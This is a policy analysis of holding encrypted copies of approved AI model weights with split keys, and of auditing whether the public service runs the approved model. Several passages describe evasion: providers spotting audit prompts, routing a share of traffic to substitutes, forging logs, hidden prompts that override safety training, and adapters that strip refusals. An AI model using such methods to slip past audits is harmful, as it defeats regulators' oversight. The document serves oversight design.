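Once the deposit passes its checks, the custodian encrypts it, which makes the files unreadable to anyone without the key. The key is a random number of about 32 bytes, regardless of the model's size, so it is easy to copy, and anyone who has a copy and can reach the drive can take the model. Splitting the key removes this single point of failure by requiring several people to act together to decrypt the files.

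The standard method is Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks another number at random, in this case 3, and uses both to define a line:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The last part means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 8, 11 and 14, and each holder receives one value and its position. If the holders of 8 and 14 meet, they can see that their values differ by 6 over two steps, so the line rises by 3 at each step. The value at x = 0 is therefore 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs also get 5.

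A single holder learns nothing about the key. The holder of 8 knows that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17, but every key from 0 to 16 fits some slope. If the key were 10, for example, the slope would be 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. In ordinary arithmetic, a holder who knew that neither number was negative could rule out every key above 8. Real schemes do the same calculation with numbers of up to 78 digits. To require three holders instead of two, they replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

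The regulator has to choose the threshold carefully, because a high one makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed key material from all three of its election trustees to count the votes. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to nullify the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. According to Turner, the association then moved to a scheme that needs only two of the three trustees and wrote clearer procedures for them.

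The threshold strongly affects the risk of losing the deposit. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share during storage, the chance of losing the deposit is 14% when all three holders must take part, 0.7% when any two of three are enough, and about 0.1% when any three of five are enough. These figures assume that the losses are independent, so the holders should not keep their shares in the same building.

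With a three-of-five scheme, Heron's regulator could also balance the parties' power by keeping two shares, giving two to the developer and giving one to a court-appointed trustee. The regulator and the trustee could then open the deposit over the developer's objection, but the regulator could not open it alone. If the regulator lost one of its shares, it would need the developer's consent, perhaps while investigating that developer. Holders should therefore prove every year that they still have their shares. They can do this without revealing a share by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one recorded on the day of the deposit.

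In the simple version of the scheme, whoever divides the key sees all of it and could keep a copy. Shoup (2025) presents a method that helps holders create a key jointly, so that no one person ever has the whole key. The method suits committees of up to about 13 members, more than a regulator is likely to need. It also supports resharing, which gives the holders new shares of the same key when one of them leaves. The old shares still work together if enough people secretly keep them, so holders have to destroy their old shares.

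The lock on a deposit restricts only the custodian, since the developer keeps its own readable weights and can still serve and change them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, which is much more intrusive. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer could not deploy the model outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a key.

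### Offline storage and working copies

The safest deposit is an encrypted drive in a vault with no network connection. A thief would have to take the drive and obtain enough shares of the key. The custodian should keep copies at more than one site, since drives fail and buildings burn down. The custodian can check for decay without decrypting the file if it records the hash of the encrypted file as well as the hashes of the original files.

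This protection ends when someone runs the model, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. During a retest, an insider who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights without holding any share of the key. Some newer chips can shield the decrypted weights from the machine's operators, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

A copy that officials open twice a year is therefore much safer than one that runs all the time. If the regulator wants to compare Heron's public answers with the approved model, it can collect the answers for a month, process them in one session, and then wipe the machine. It would learn of a substitution a few weeks later than with a permanently running copy, which seems acceptable for most purposes. During an urgent investigation, the regulator could open the deposit at once.

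### Who may open a deposit

The rules should state what officials may use the copy for, because a key that unlocks it for a safety test also unlocks it for an intelligence project. The obvious permitted uses are repeating an approved test and investigating a serious incident. Lending the weights to a national laboratory for research should require the developer's consent or separate legal authority.

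For each opening, a senior official would sign an order stating the reason, tests, machine, staff and end date. The key holders would check that the order meets the rules before releasing their shares. They should refuse an order that gives no permitted reason, but leave the regulator to judge whether the investigation is wise. The developer would normally receive notice, but the regulator could delay it with the trustee's agreement if it suspects that the developer would alter its public service before the comparison.

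The custodian also needs a log that nobody can secretly change. The Sigstore software can record each signing in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Developers can monitor that log for signatures they did not make. A custodian could record each use of the key in the same way and let the model's developer monitor the entries. The log might have to be private, because a public one could reveal the existence of an unreleased model.

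Each log entry should record the order, the holders who released shares, the hash of the files before loading, the tests, the outputs and when staff wiped the machine. Someone with control of the machine could still save a copy of the weights without logging it, so the custodian also needs physical controls, such as a room without network connections and a search of any storage device that leaves it.

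### Storage and new versions

Storage is cheap enough for frequent deposits. If a developer released a new version the size of Kimi K3 every month, each deposit would take up about 7.2 terabytes (5.6 for the full weights and 1.56 for the rounded version that Willison measured), or 86 terabytes a year. A custodian that kept every deposit for five years would eventually hold 60 of them, totaling 430 terabytes. Copies at three sites would take up about 1,300 terabytes. At an assumed $50 a terabyte, the drives would cost around $65,000.

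Staff time would cost far more. Every deposit needs a secure transfer, a completeness check, a new key and several people to hold shares of that key. The custodian should still use a separate key for each of the 60 deposits, because if they all shared one, officials who opened one deposit could read the rest.

Requiring new weight files whenever the hash of the served weights changes would be a better rule than relying on product names. It would cover new adapters and new rounded versions, which are usually much smaller than the full set. GPT-4o kept its name through a training update, and a small change in version number can accompany a large change in the model. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, for the Chinese technology site IT Home, that Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, but that Moonshot trained it further across hundreds of fields and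 replaced some of the layers that relate distant parts of a text.

A change to the software or settings used with the weights should not require a full new deposit. OpenAI's configuration codes change so often that a full deposit for each change would overwhelm any custodian. When a developer edits a system prompt, filter or default setting, it could send only the changed files and a new signed manifest. These files are mostly small, and they would have captured the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints. Anthropic noted that each of those changes affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so the developer should also record who received each version and when. When the developer adopts new chips or server software, it could repeat the sample tests and report the results.

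A deposit need not require a new approval. If Heron's developer finds a dangerous flaw, it should be able to repair the public service immediately and deposit the changed files within a few days. A long run of small edits, none of which looks important, is harder to handle. The regulator would still have to repeat its sample tests on the public service from time to time to catch their combined effect.

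### Keeping and destroying copies

The regulator has good reason to keep Heron's March version for as long as the developer serves it, and for some time afterwards in case of complaints or lawsuits. That extra time could be five years, the period the FRONTIER Act sets for supporting materials. A court dispute should suspend the deadline for deleting the copy. Keeping copies much longer would be less worthwhile, because the custodian would also have to maintain old chips and software to run them faithfully.

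Nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been destroyed, but the custodian can make its encrypted copies unreadable, including any on forgotten backup drives, by destroying the key. In a three-of-five scheme, at least three holders must destroy their shares so that too few remain to recover the key. This happened by accident in the cryptographers' election, when one necessary key was lost and nobody could decrypt the votes.

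The holders should destroy their shares of the key in front of witnesses, including one from the developer, and the custodian should destroy the drives as well in case someone saved the key. Neither step removes copies of the weights that someone made while the deposit was open. A signed certificate can list both steps and every earlier opening in the log, so that the developer knows when someone had a chance to make a copy.

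The manifest, signatures and test results don't contain the weights, so the regulator can keep them indefinitely and use them to identify any copy of Heron that the developer later produces.

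## Using the held copy to check the model the public is served

A custodian with runnable weights can put the same questions to the approved model and compare its answers with Heron's public ones, or calculate how likely the approved model was to produce a given public answer. If the developer supplies its logs, the custodian can also redo the calculation behind that answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). A hash would not help a custodian that can see only the public answers, because checking it requires access to the deployed weights.

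Researchers developed most of these methods to check companies that resell access to open models, because anyone can download their weights as a reference. Outsiders have no such reference for a closed model, so a regulator would need a held copy to use the same methods. The experiments that checked a service against known weights used models with up to about 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

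### Why the same weights give different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model calculates a score for every possible next token. Software turns these scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

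Some variation remains even then, because rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order depends on the chips and on how many requests a server handles together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. Many large models also send each token through only some parts of the network, and other users' requests can affect which parts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared commercial services with the researchers' own copies of two models on 100 questions at temperature zero, and the answers never matched exactly.

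Large services use several kinds of chips and change their software often, so the same weights can give different answers. The custodian has to judge whether the difference between the held copy's answers and the public model's is larger than these variations alone would produce.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The least demanding method requires only an ordinary user's access. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave a service and a reference copy the same 25 prompts, each a short extract from Wikipedia, and collected about ten continuations per prompt from each. They then counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If the service uses the reference model, its continuations should match the reference's about as often as the reference's match one another. They simulated how much these rates differ by chance when both batches come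 from one model, and flagged a service only if a gap as large as its own would occur less than 5% of the time.

In simulations, this test detected rounded or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77%. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It caught nearly every swap for a different model, although the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's published weights by as much as a different model would.

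A dishonest provider can defeat this test by using a substitute model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the larger models tested were easier to distinguish from their 8-bit versions than the smaller models were from theirs. But when the 8-bit version answered only 20% of requests, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest service.

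*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes more use of the reference copy. The test sends each of 100 prompts from real conversations to the service once and to the copy 100 times. It scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens the answer's words tend to fall, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's 100. If the service is running the same model as the copy, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks, and too many at one end suggests that it is running a different model.

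Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over shares of substituted answers ranging from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three small models, their test averaged 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for Gao and colleagues' test. For 8-bit versions of two of the models, their test averaged 5%, the rate expected by chance. It averaged 86% to 90% when the provider secretly added a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training.

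They also measured false alarms by running the same model on a different kind of chip. Their own test flagged 6% to 9% of these honest trials and the older one 8% to 14%, although both were set to flag 5%. A trivial difference in formatting can cause many more false alarms. One real service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the older test flagged it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

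### Comparing token probabilities

Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Suppose Heron continues a recipe with "eggs" 52% of the time and an altered version does so 50% of the time. A custodian would need thousands of answers to notice the difference from the text alone, but could see it almost at once in the probabilities.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the letter "x", ask for one token, and average the probabilities over several requests. They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Gao and colleagues' older test scored 0.670. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices they used, checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the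 older test.

All of the methods had much more trouble detecting small adapters. In one model, a step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The researchers could not tell from the probabilities whether a company had changed its model or only its chips, but a regulator could require the company to explain.

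This kind of monitoring doesn't need a held copy, because it compares a service with its own past behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need probabilities either. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the weights can change which is more likely. For most of the services tested, it found enough such prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit that takes its reference answers from another service instead of from weights. Heron's regulator could likewise record a set of answers in March and repeat the prompts in May.

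But stored answers cover only the prompts officials thought of in March, and the developer could learn to recognise those prompts as officials repeated them. With the weights, the custodian can write new prompts for every check. It can also run the journalist's questions from May on the March model.

The custodian would often need legal powers to see the public service's probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned them. Anthropic's service did not return them in March 2025. Even when a service does, its probabilities may not exactly match those from the custodian's copy, because the same weights can produce different probabilities on different chips and software.

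### Recomputing logged answers

The most sensitive methods require the developer to keep records that the custodian can check against the weights. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values.

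This check has a gap that matters more to a regulator than to a customer. A provider could have a different model write the answer, then run the approved model over the finished text and record the approved model's fingerprint. Doing this would save a company less money than simply swapping models, because it would still have to run the approved one, but a developer that wanted to hide a change in behaviour might accept the extra expense.

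Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the software chose each token. The software's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. A common procedure adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "eggs" has a score of 4.0 and "butter" 3.8, so either word would look reasonable without the seed. If the seed gives random amounts of 0.3 for "eggs" and 0.9 for "butter", the totals are 4.3 and 4.7, and the software should choose "butter". If the log shows "eggs", the custodian records a difference of 0.4.

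With a shared seed, an honest provider and the verifier chose the same token more than 98% of the time. An altered model often chooses the same token too, so the custodian has to average the gaps over many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the study found an average gap of 0.02 for honest answers produced on a different kind of chip and 0.05 for answers from a 4-bit version. The gaps for individual tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.26, much larger than the difference between those averages.

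Suppose the custodian sets its alarm at 0.035, halfway between the two averages. If the gaps are independent, the average of n gaps has a standard deviation of about 0.26/√n. With 100 tokens, that is 0.026, larger than the 0.015 between the alarm and either average, so the custodian would misjudge about 28% of batches. The error rate falls to about 3% with 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.1% with 3,000.

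Karvonen and colleagues need fewer tokens because they cap the rare extreme gaps, which would otherwise distort the average. The table gives their results for the same model. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered service looks worse than one from the unaltered service, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change to the service | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
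|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Ten thousand tokens are only about 7,500 words, so the custodian would not need many answers. But the developer would have to record its seeds and disclose how its software picks tokens. It would also have to log any hidden reasoning the model wrote before its visible answer, because each token depends on all the text before it. The researchers did not test the method on services that use a small model to draft tokens for a larger one to approve, a common way to save time.

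The custodian must also know that the logs are genuine. A developer could serve an altered Heron and later generate logs with the approved one. The custodian can prevent this by asking its own questions as an ordinary customer, keeping the answers, and demanding the logs of those conversations. If the developer had to submit a hash of each day's logs before learning which conversations the custodian would check, it could not rewrite them afterwards. Checking only the custodian's own conversations would also spare officials from reading those of real users.

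### Setting the tolerance

The custodian sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. Ong and colleagues ran the same models on different chips and software, and counted how many of the 128 recorded values differed in rough size when recomputed. The worst honest run had 28 mismatches, so they allowed up to 38. They then added hidden system prompts, including a short one telling the model always to praise tacos. Even the least disruptive prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, and switching to a different model caused at least 125. With such a wide margin, they had no false alarms or missed changes. They expected the margin to be much narrower for 8-bit rounding and slight fine-tuning.

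The ranges often overlap, and the regulator then has to decide which differences to accept. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program for running models differed from their reference about as much as the 8-bit rounding in the table did. If they had accepted that program as legitimate, they could not have objected to the rounding. They left the program out of their main results. Heron's developer would have an incentive to ask the regulator to approve many chips and programs, because each addition could make a real substitution harder to detect.

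A separate tolerance for each approved configuration would reduce this problem. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several existing tests for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, which makes an honest provider's new settings look like a substitution. The custodian could instead measure the variation on each type of chip when the developer deposits the weights, and require the developer to log which type produced each answer. Karvonen and colleagues could detect even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

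### Hidden prompts, filters and small fine-tunes

Differences in parts of the serving stack other than the weights can cause false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that served the same small Llama model. Two companies served something close to what they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three were using an older chat template, which probably explained much of the difference.

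The experiments with jailbreaking and tacos suggest that an unapproved system prompt is one of the easier changes to detect once the held copy uses the approved prompts and template. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count three real incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. But the custodian might miss a prompt that applies only to certain subjects if its questions don't cover them.

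Filters cause a different problem because they act outside the model. If a filter replaces an answer with a standard refusal, the approved weights may be very unlikely to produce that text, and the custodian could mistake the refusal for the output of a new model. If the developer switches a filter off, ordinary answers stay the same, so the custodian would have to send requests that the filter should block to detect the change. If a router chooses between two approved models, the custodian needs copies of both and a record of which one answered.

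Small fine-tunes are the most worrying case because they can be dangerous yet hard to detect statistically. A small adapter might remove Heron's refusals on chemical weapons and leave its recipes and essays almost untouched. Zhu and colleagues did detect adapter training on 500 examples within the first pass, but they trained much more aggressively than Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did. For changes like this, the custodian should test the behaviour directly. If the held copy refuses 98% of a set of new questions about chemical weapons and the public service refuses 60%, comparing the refusal rates is enough to show that the two differ.

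### Developers that recognise test traffic

All these checks fail if the developer can tell which requests come from the custodian. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, then answers matches with the approved model and all other prompts with a cheaper one. Repeated Wikipedia extracts or a single letter "x" sent every hour would be easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could also behave honestly only at temperature zero, the setting that auditors without seeds have to use.

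The custodian can make its requests harder to recognise by using ordinary prompts, sending each one only once, and spreading them over many accounts and payment methods. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be hard to recognise, but they had not tried it against a provider that knew how it worked. A held copy helps because it can supply reference answers for any prompt, including ones that resemble a real customer's work.

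The developer could still send only a small share of traffic to another model. In the worked example, if the 4-bit version wrote 10% of the tokens, the average gap would rise from 0.02 to only 0.023. That increase is a tenth of what it would be if the 4-bit version wrote every token, so the custodian would need 100 times as many tokens, or 300,000 instead of 3,000, for the same error rate. Judging each long answer separately would work better, since a random sample of 30 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one from the substitute. With so many separate checks, however, the custodian would need stronger evidence before flagging any one answer, to avoid false alarms on answers from the correct model.

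If the developer switches models only for particular customers or subjects, a modest random sample is unlikely to reveal it. The custodian would need a tip, such as the journalist's story, to know where to look.

### The cost of running the copy

The calculations themselves are cheap. Zhu and colleagues' test requires the copy to write 10,000 answers of up to 30 tokens each, or at most 300,000 tokens in total. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost under $1.50. Recomputing logged answers is cheaper still, because the model reads the whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

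The custodian's main expense would be a machine large enough to hold the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would fill 20 of them, and at two bytes per weight the model would fill 70, with no room left for calculations. Three servers with eight chips each could hold the 1.56-terabyte version. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 24 chips would cost $720,000, and the custodian would also have to pay for networking, power, staff and a secure room. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. Size also limited earlier research. Most users could not run Llama 3.1 405B themselves, so for that model Gao and colleagues compared companies' services only with one another.

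The machine would stand idle most of the time if officials ran it only for occasional checks. Renting chips from a cloud company would be cheaper but would put the decrypted weights on that company's computers. A government laboratory that already owns a suitable machine, as Los Alamos does, could avoid much of the expense, though its chips might differ from the developer's. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic checks on a small share of a provider's requests. These checks slow the service by less than 1% and would not require the regulator to run a copy of the model.

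### Which substitutions each method catches

A sensible regulator would start with cheap monitoring of the public service and use the held copy when something changed. It would compare the two models' answers to new, ordinary-looking prompts, ask directly about the behaviour it had approved, and demand the logs of its own conversations if the results looked wrong.

| Method | Access to the service | Needs the held copy? | Usually catches | Often misses |
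|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating old prompts | Answers, preferably with probabilities | No | Most changes to the full set of weights | Small adapters, and the cause of a change |
| Comparing answers to new prompts | Answers | Yes | A different model, many 4-bit versions, strong hidden prompts | 8-bit rounding, substitution of a small share of answers |
| Comparing probabilities with the copy | Answers and probabilities | Yes | Rounding and new versions of the model | Small adapters, and changes no larger than the variation between chips |
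| Recomputing logged answers | Answers, seeds and full logs | Yes | Rounding, hidden prompts, answers written by another model | Very slight fine-tunes, and substitutions outside the sample |
| Asking about a specific behaviour | Answers | Only to retest the approved model | Lost refusals, missing filters | Any behaviour that officials did not think to test |

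## What source code escrow and software held by regulators have shown

Companies and governments kept copies of other firms' software long before anyone suggested depositing model weights. They mostly kept source code, the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read. An inspector who approves the source code therefore still has to show that the binary in use came from it, and this step has caused much of the trouble.

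### Commercial escrow

A source code escrow agreement is between a software vendor, its customer and a neutral agent. According to Vaquill's *Source code escrow*, a commercial guide to these contracts, the vendor deposits the code and, ideally, the other materials needed to build and run it. The agent releases the deposit to the customer only if an event listed in the contract occurs, typically the vendor's insolvency or failure to maintain the product. The customer also needs a licence broad enough to use the code, since having a copy does not give it that right.

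A deposit can be useless when the customer opens it. Escode, which sells escrow services, warns in *Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage* that deposits may be out of date or lack files that the compiler needs. Sometimes the vendor cannot deposit everything. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker comes from another company. The vendor may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have no right to put it in escrow. Heron's developer would have the same problem if it licensed a misuse filter from another company.

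Agents therefore sell several levels of checks, which Escode's *Depositing documentation* describes. Deposit validation confirms that the right files are there, open properly, and contain no viruses. Build verification confirms that the source code compiles into a working application, and deployment verification tests whether the application can be set up and run. In Escode's *Standard Build Verification*, consultants watch the vendor rebuild the application on the vendor's own computers, so a file missing from the deposit could go unnoticed if those computers already had it. In Escode's *Independent Build and Replicate Verification*, the consultants rebuild the whole system themselves, including its cloud services, and load sample data to see whether it works. The customer can send someone to watch.

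All these warnings come from companies with a commercial interest. There appear to be no public figures, even from the escrow firms, on how many deposits prove incomplete or how often agents release them. The risk of a bad deposit is plausible, but a regulator can't estimate its size from the commercial escrow market.

Vaquill also cautions that escrow suits software the customer can run on its own machines better than online services that many customers share, because the code for a shared service may not work without the vendor's live systems. The public usually uses frontier models through such shared services.

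A customer arranges source code escrow so that it can keep operating if the vendor disappears. A regulator would want to open its copy of Heron while the developer was still in business, perhaps over the developer's objections. Under the release conditions of a commercial contract, it couldn't open the copy when it most needed to. The usual verification, which checks that the deposit can be built into a working program, is enough for a customer worried about continuity. It would not be enough for a regulator, because that program could still differ from the one that passed the regulator's tests or the one now in use.

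### How American laboratories build voting software

The United States has a deposit scheme for voting machines that was designed to make this comparison possible. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems and accredits the laboratories that test them. Vendors must deposit their software in an EAC-approved repository before they can get a federal certificate (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*). The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* sets out the detailed rules. The commission was still using this version in January 2026, when it issued *NOC 26-01 EOL Certification Review* (2026), a notice about retired systems.

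Under these rules the laboratory, not the manufacturer, makes the final binary in a procedure called a trusted build. Laboratory staff first review the source code and record a hash of each module. They completely erase a computer and install the compiler and other tools on it. According to the EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?*, they get ordinary commercial software, such as the operating system, from trusted outside sources and check its hashes as well. They then load the source code, confirm that it has not changed since the review, and compile it. The manufacturer may watch but does not control the computer. Before testing ends, the laboratory installs the new binary on the voting machines under test, so that the tested and deposited software are the same.

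The laboratory records hashes throughout the process, so a later mismatch can help investigators find where a change occurred.

| What the laboratory hashes | What a later mismatch could mean |
|---|---|
| Reviewed source code | Someone changed the code after the review |
| Build environment | Someone changed the compiler or its settings |
| Binaries and installation disks | The copy sent to counties is not the one the laboratory made |
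| Files on the tested machines | A county's machine is running different software |

The laboratory then gives the EAC the source code, the binaries, the scripts that control the build, the installation disks, the technical documents and any passwords needed to open the files. The deposit also includes instructions for compiling everything again, with the hardware required, because voting systems often have to work for well over a decade. The laboratory also hands over the storage drive from the computer that made the build, or a virtual machine, which is a file that reproduces a whole computer in software.

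Laboratories can reuse the stored build environment when a manufacturer modifies its system. They retrieve the environment, check its hash, add the changed files and compile a new version. If the environment is missing or fails the check, they have to rebuild it from scratch. A reference copy of Heron could similarly give evaluators a known starting point for testing an update.

The EAC also gives a modified system a new certification number, and the manufacturer must change the system's name or version number unless the commission has approved the modification as minor. Any unauthorised modification voids the certificate. Under a similar rule, GPT-4o could not have kept its name after its training update unless a regulator had accepted the update as minor.

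### Checking the machines in use

County officials do not need the source code to check that their machines run the certified software. The EAC's *Cochise County One Pager* (2026), a summary of a review in Arizona, explains that the laboratory generates hashes for each component during certification. Reviewers can compare these with hashes of the software on a county's equipment. Manufacturers have to supply a tool for this, such as a disk that starts the machine without its normal software and calculates the hashes.

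Comparing hashes can still work well years after certification. In Scott County, Iowa, the voting machines that federal staff reviewed matched the laboratory's hashes, according to the EAC's *Scott County Fielded System Review One Pager* (2026). The county was using ES&S's EVS 6.3.0.0, which was certified in November 2022. The reviewers also checked that the hardware and software were within the scope of that certificate, since running the correct program on unapproved equipment would still be a problem.

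But many places may never make the comparison. Citizen Portal reported that when the EAC (2025) reviewed Delaware County, Pennsylvania, EAC staff praised the county as one of only a few in the state that check hashes. James Allen, the county's chief election director, and others described the check as a voluntary extra. Allen said of the standard, "It's gotta be an exact match." A regulator that could hash Heron's files on the developer's servers would have an equally clear standard, whereas one that compared answers would have to argue about how much difference to allow. In either case, the law would have to require somebody to do the check.

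Officials also need a checking tool they can trust. WhoWhatWhy, a news site, reported on documents from the Texas secretary of state about the methods of ES&S, a voting machine company. The company's script for checking election-management software had a bug that could make it report a match when there was none. ES&S also ran the checks itself instead of leaving them to local officials, which one examiner compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. Texas certified a new ES&S system despite these concerns. WhoWhatWhy said that none of this proved fraud in any election.

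The EAC's current manual deals with part of this problem by requiring laboratories to test the manufacturer's checking tool along with the voting system. The commission may also review the tool, but the manufacturer still writes it. An AI regulator could more easily avoid relying on a developer's own tool, because standard programs for calculating a SHA-256 hash are free and come from many sources. An inspector could run two of them on Heron's files and investigate if the results differed.

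In an older survey of state laws on voting machines, staff at the US Election Assistance Commission found that some states required federal certification, while others required only testing by an accredited laboratory. Some had no legal requirement but used the federal programme anyway. A voting machine can therefore be legal in one state without the federal deposit that another requires.

The EAC's January 2026 notice also covers retired systems. When a manufacturer retires a system and stops supporting it, the commission withdraws the certificate but keeps the historical records public. It does not treat the withdrawal as a punishment or as a sign that the original approval was wrong. AI developers retire models much more often, so a regulator that approved models would need a similar routine procedure.

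### The National Software Reference Library

NIST runs a more general collection, the National Software Reference Library. It keeps copies of software and publishes hashes of the files. Police and other investigators use the hashes to recognise known files on a seized computer, so they can spend their time on the rest.

Under VVSG 1.0, the first version of the federal voting guidelines, the library was also to produce reference information for certified voting software, unless a state election office designated another repository. According to NIST's *Test Assertions for VVSG 1.0 Section 7.4.5* (2015), the testing laboratories would send their certified binaries on unalterable storage media, and local jurisdictions would send the software specific to their elections. The repository could then provide complete copies, hashes or digital signatures for comparison.

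Thousands of people can check files against a list of hashes, while only the library has to keep the originals. A regulator could likewise publish Heron's hash, and an inspector in any country could use it to check the deployed file if the developer gave them access to that file.

An investigator learns more from a match than from a mismatch. A file whose hash is not in the library might be malicious, or it might be last week's update to a common program. The library has to keep adding new versions to stay as useful. A regulator would have the same problem with a model whose weights change every few weeks, and would need the developer to register the hash of each new version before using it.

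The library's originals are useful even though most people need only the hashes. Cryptographers sometimes find weaknesses in old hash methods, and calculating a new hash with a better method requires the original file. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, which had once been a standard. For Heron, this is a reason for someone to preserve the approved weights, though the developer could do so as well as the regulator could. In March, the regulator could also record hashes made with two different methods, which would take almost no extra work.

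### Ronald Harris and Nevada's slot machines

Ronald Harris had more to gain by altering the software he checked than voting officials or NIST's librarians do. He worked for Nevada's gambling regulator, the Gaming Control Board, whose agents visited casinos and connected laptops to slot machines to check that they worked correctly. Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven-year prison term*, the program installed itself on a machine when an agent connected a laptop. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence. An agent could have spread the program during an ordinary inspection without knowing about the scheme.

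By late 1994 Harris could cheat without tampering with the machines. He had written a program that predicted the results of certain electronic games, including slot poker and keno (where players bet on which numbers will come up). That December, he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, used it to win $10,000 from a keno machine in Las Vegas in less than five minutes.

They then went to Atlantic City and won $100,000 at keno. Police arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid, and Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors used tax forms to trace at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, but admitted that nobody knew the total. Harris's lawyer said his client had personally made only $15,000 in profit.

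The case also damaged trust in the rest of the agency, which had to defend its honesty as well as its procedures. Harris accused colleagues of misconduct, including giving out licences under political pressure. The state attorney general's office reported, in a letter in the Las Vegas Sun's *Public comment inappropriate*, that it had investigated his allegations and found them unsubstantiated.

It is unclear what the Nevada Gaming Control Board changed because of Harris. Its *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices* define a type of memory that nobody can alter while it is inside a machine. Storing a machine's program in such memory would help it resist tampering through a laptop, but would not have stopped Harris from predicting results.

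Heron's regulator would have to guard against both of his methods. To hash the file on the developer's servers, an inspector has to connect a tool to a working system. If the tool could write to those servers, a dishonest inspector could use it to alter the model or install a program that steals it. The tool should therefore be permitted only to read the file and report the hash. The developer should be able to examine the tool beforehand, and someone other than its author should approve each new version.

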